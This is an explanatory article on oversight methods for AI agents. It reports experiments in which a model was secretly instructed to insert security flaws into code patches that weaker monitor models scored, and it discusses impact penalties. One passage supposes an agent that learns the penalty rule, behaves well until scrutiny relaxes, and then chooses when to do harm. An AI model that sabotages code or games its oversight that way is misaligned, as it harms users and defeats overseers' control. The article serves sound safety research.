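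In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the agent had secret instructions to insert. The least thorough was always honest and served as a₀. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. For comparison, the last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the expected result of choosing randomly between the unconstrained agent and the cautious patch, with the odds set to deploy the same share of flawed patches.

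| Rule | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues a lottery would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method keeps the rate of flawed patches close to the target, as the theorem predicts. Most of this control comes from the feedback after each issue, which shows for certain whether the deployed patch contained a flaw. If it did, the method deploys later patches more cautiously. Using the overseers' scores solves one to four more issues out of 300 than the lottery does. However, the lottery has an unfair advantage, because the designer would have to know in advance how often the unconstrained agent deploys a flawed patch.

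A replication with models from the GPT-5.4 family also suggests that the feedback is mainly what keeps the rate near its target. With a target of 10%, ten overseers gave a rate of 9.7% and a single overseer gave 12.2%. The feedback also lets the method adapt. When Overman and Bayati raised the chance of a flaw from 20% to 80% partway through, with a target of 5%, their method deployed flawed patches in 6.1% of cases after the increase. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold did so in 18.2%.

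They also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with ethical choices. These games have no option to do nothing, so a₀ was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. In one game, a target of 10% cut the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the unconstrained agent's reward.

The most direct comparison with AUP used a gridworld where the agent crosses a field of animals that become more numerous in summer. Both methods computed the same one-step penalty from optimal auxiliary values and differed only in whether λ was fixed or adjustable. The adjustable version earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed version earned 62, at nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5%, respectively). With a fixed λ, the agent stood still for up to 33 steps in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

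The agent's future policy doesn't affect this penalty as long as the overseers judge only the current action, but it could if they also consider what the agent will do next. Suppose a patch opens a security hole that the agent promises to close in the next patch. Whether this is a serious change depends on what the agent does next, and an overseer who tries to predict that is informally running an own-policy rollout.

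Past behaviour affects the penalty through λ. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03, so nine harmless actions cancel the effect of one harmful one. An agent that understood the rule could behave well until λ was low and then choose when to do harm. The long-run rate of harm would still meet the target, which limits how often harm occurs but not how bad each case is. Overman and Bayati note that their method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

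### Breaking the circle in practice

No one appears to have published a test of own-policy rollouts in relative reachability or AUP. Lindner and colleagues left them to future work. The closest experiment, which Vaskov and colleagues ran with simulated vehicles, covers only a list of known safety violations.

To use own-policy rollouts, a designer could compute the penalty from a frozen copy of the agent's policy. While the copy stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reward and any standard algorithm applies. Replacing the copy with each newly trained policy is the same retraining that may or may not settle on a self-consistent policy. A lagged copy, which follows the agent's policy after a delay or in small steps, is a smoother version of this retraining. Many learning algorithms, including the DQN agent that Turner and colleagues ran on SafeLife for comparison, already use lagged copies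 to stabilise their value estimates.

A copy approximates the true own-policy penalty well when the policy changes slowly, but the outcome can still depend on the first copy, as it did for the robot with a vase in its path. A designer can therefore start with a copy that does nothing. The first round then uses ordinary inaction rollouts, so if λ is above 1 the robot learns to spare the vase, and every later copy spares it too.

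On SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised λ slowly because an agent that faces a large penalty too early learns to do nothing. With a regularly updated copy, this schedule would be dangerous because the copy would learn to break the vase while λ was still low. A designer could avoid this by keeping the inactive copy until λ reaches its final value.

A fixed default policy completely removes the penalty's circular dependence on the agent's own future policy. The default approximates what a typical driver or robot would do next, so its accuracy depends on how closely the agent resembles it. A frozen copy of the agent's policy that the designer never updates is a special case of a fixed default.

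One way to shorten the rollout is to have the simulated agent follow its own policy for n steps after the pause and then do nothing. The model then has fewer steps to predict, and the penalty no longer depends on what the agent would do after those steps. But the penalty still depends on the agent's immediate plans, and this dependence distorts it most. If the robot would break the vase at its first opportunity after the pause, a single step of its own policy reduces the deviation from 1 to 0.1.

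Naiff and Goel describe another way to avoid a fixed rollout. At each decision, the agent chooses a policy for the next several steps, and the designer compares its result with the result of doing nothing for the same period. This amounts to a short initial inaction baseline that restarts with each new plan. The best option for the robot at the front door would then be the single plan "go out and close the door".

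But the robot must carry out the plan without reconsidering. Many planning agents choose again after every step, and if this robot does so at the open door, the comparison restarts and it leaves the door open. Longer plans also bring back offsetting within a single plan. Naiff and Goel consider a limited period a possible compromise, because undoing an old change may do serious harm if people have come to rely on it.
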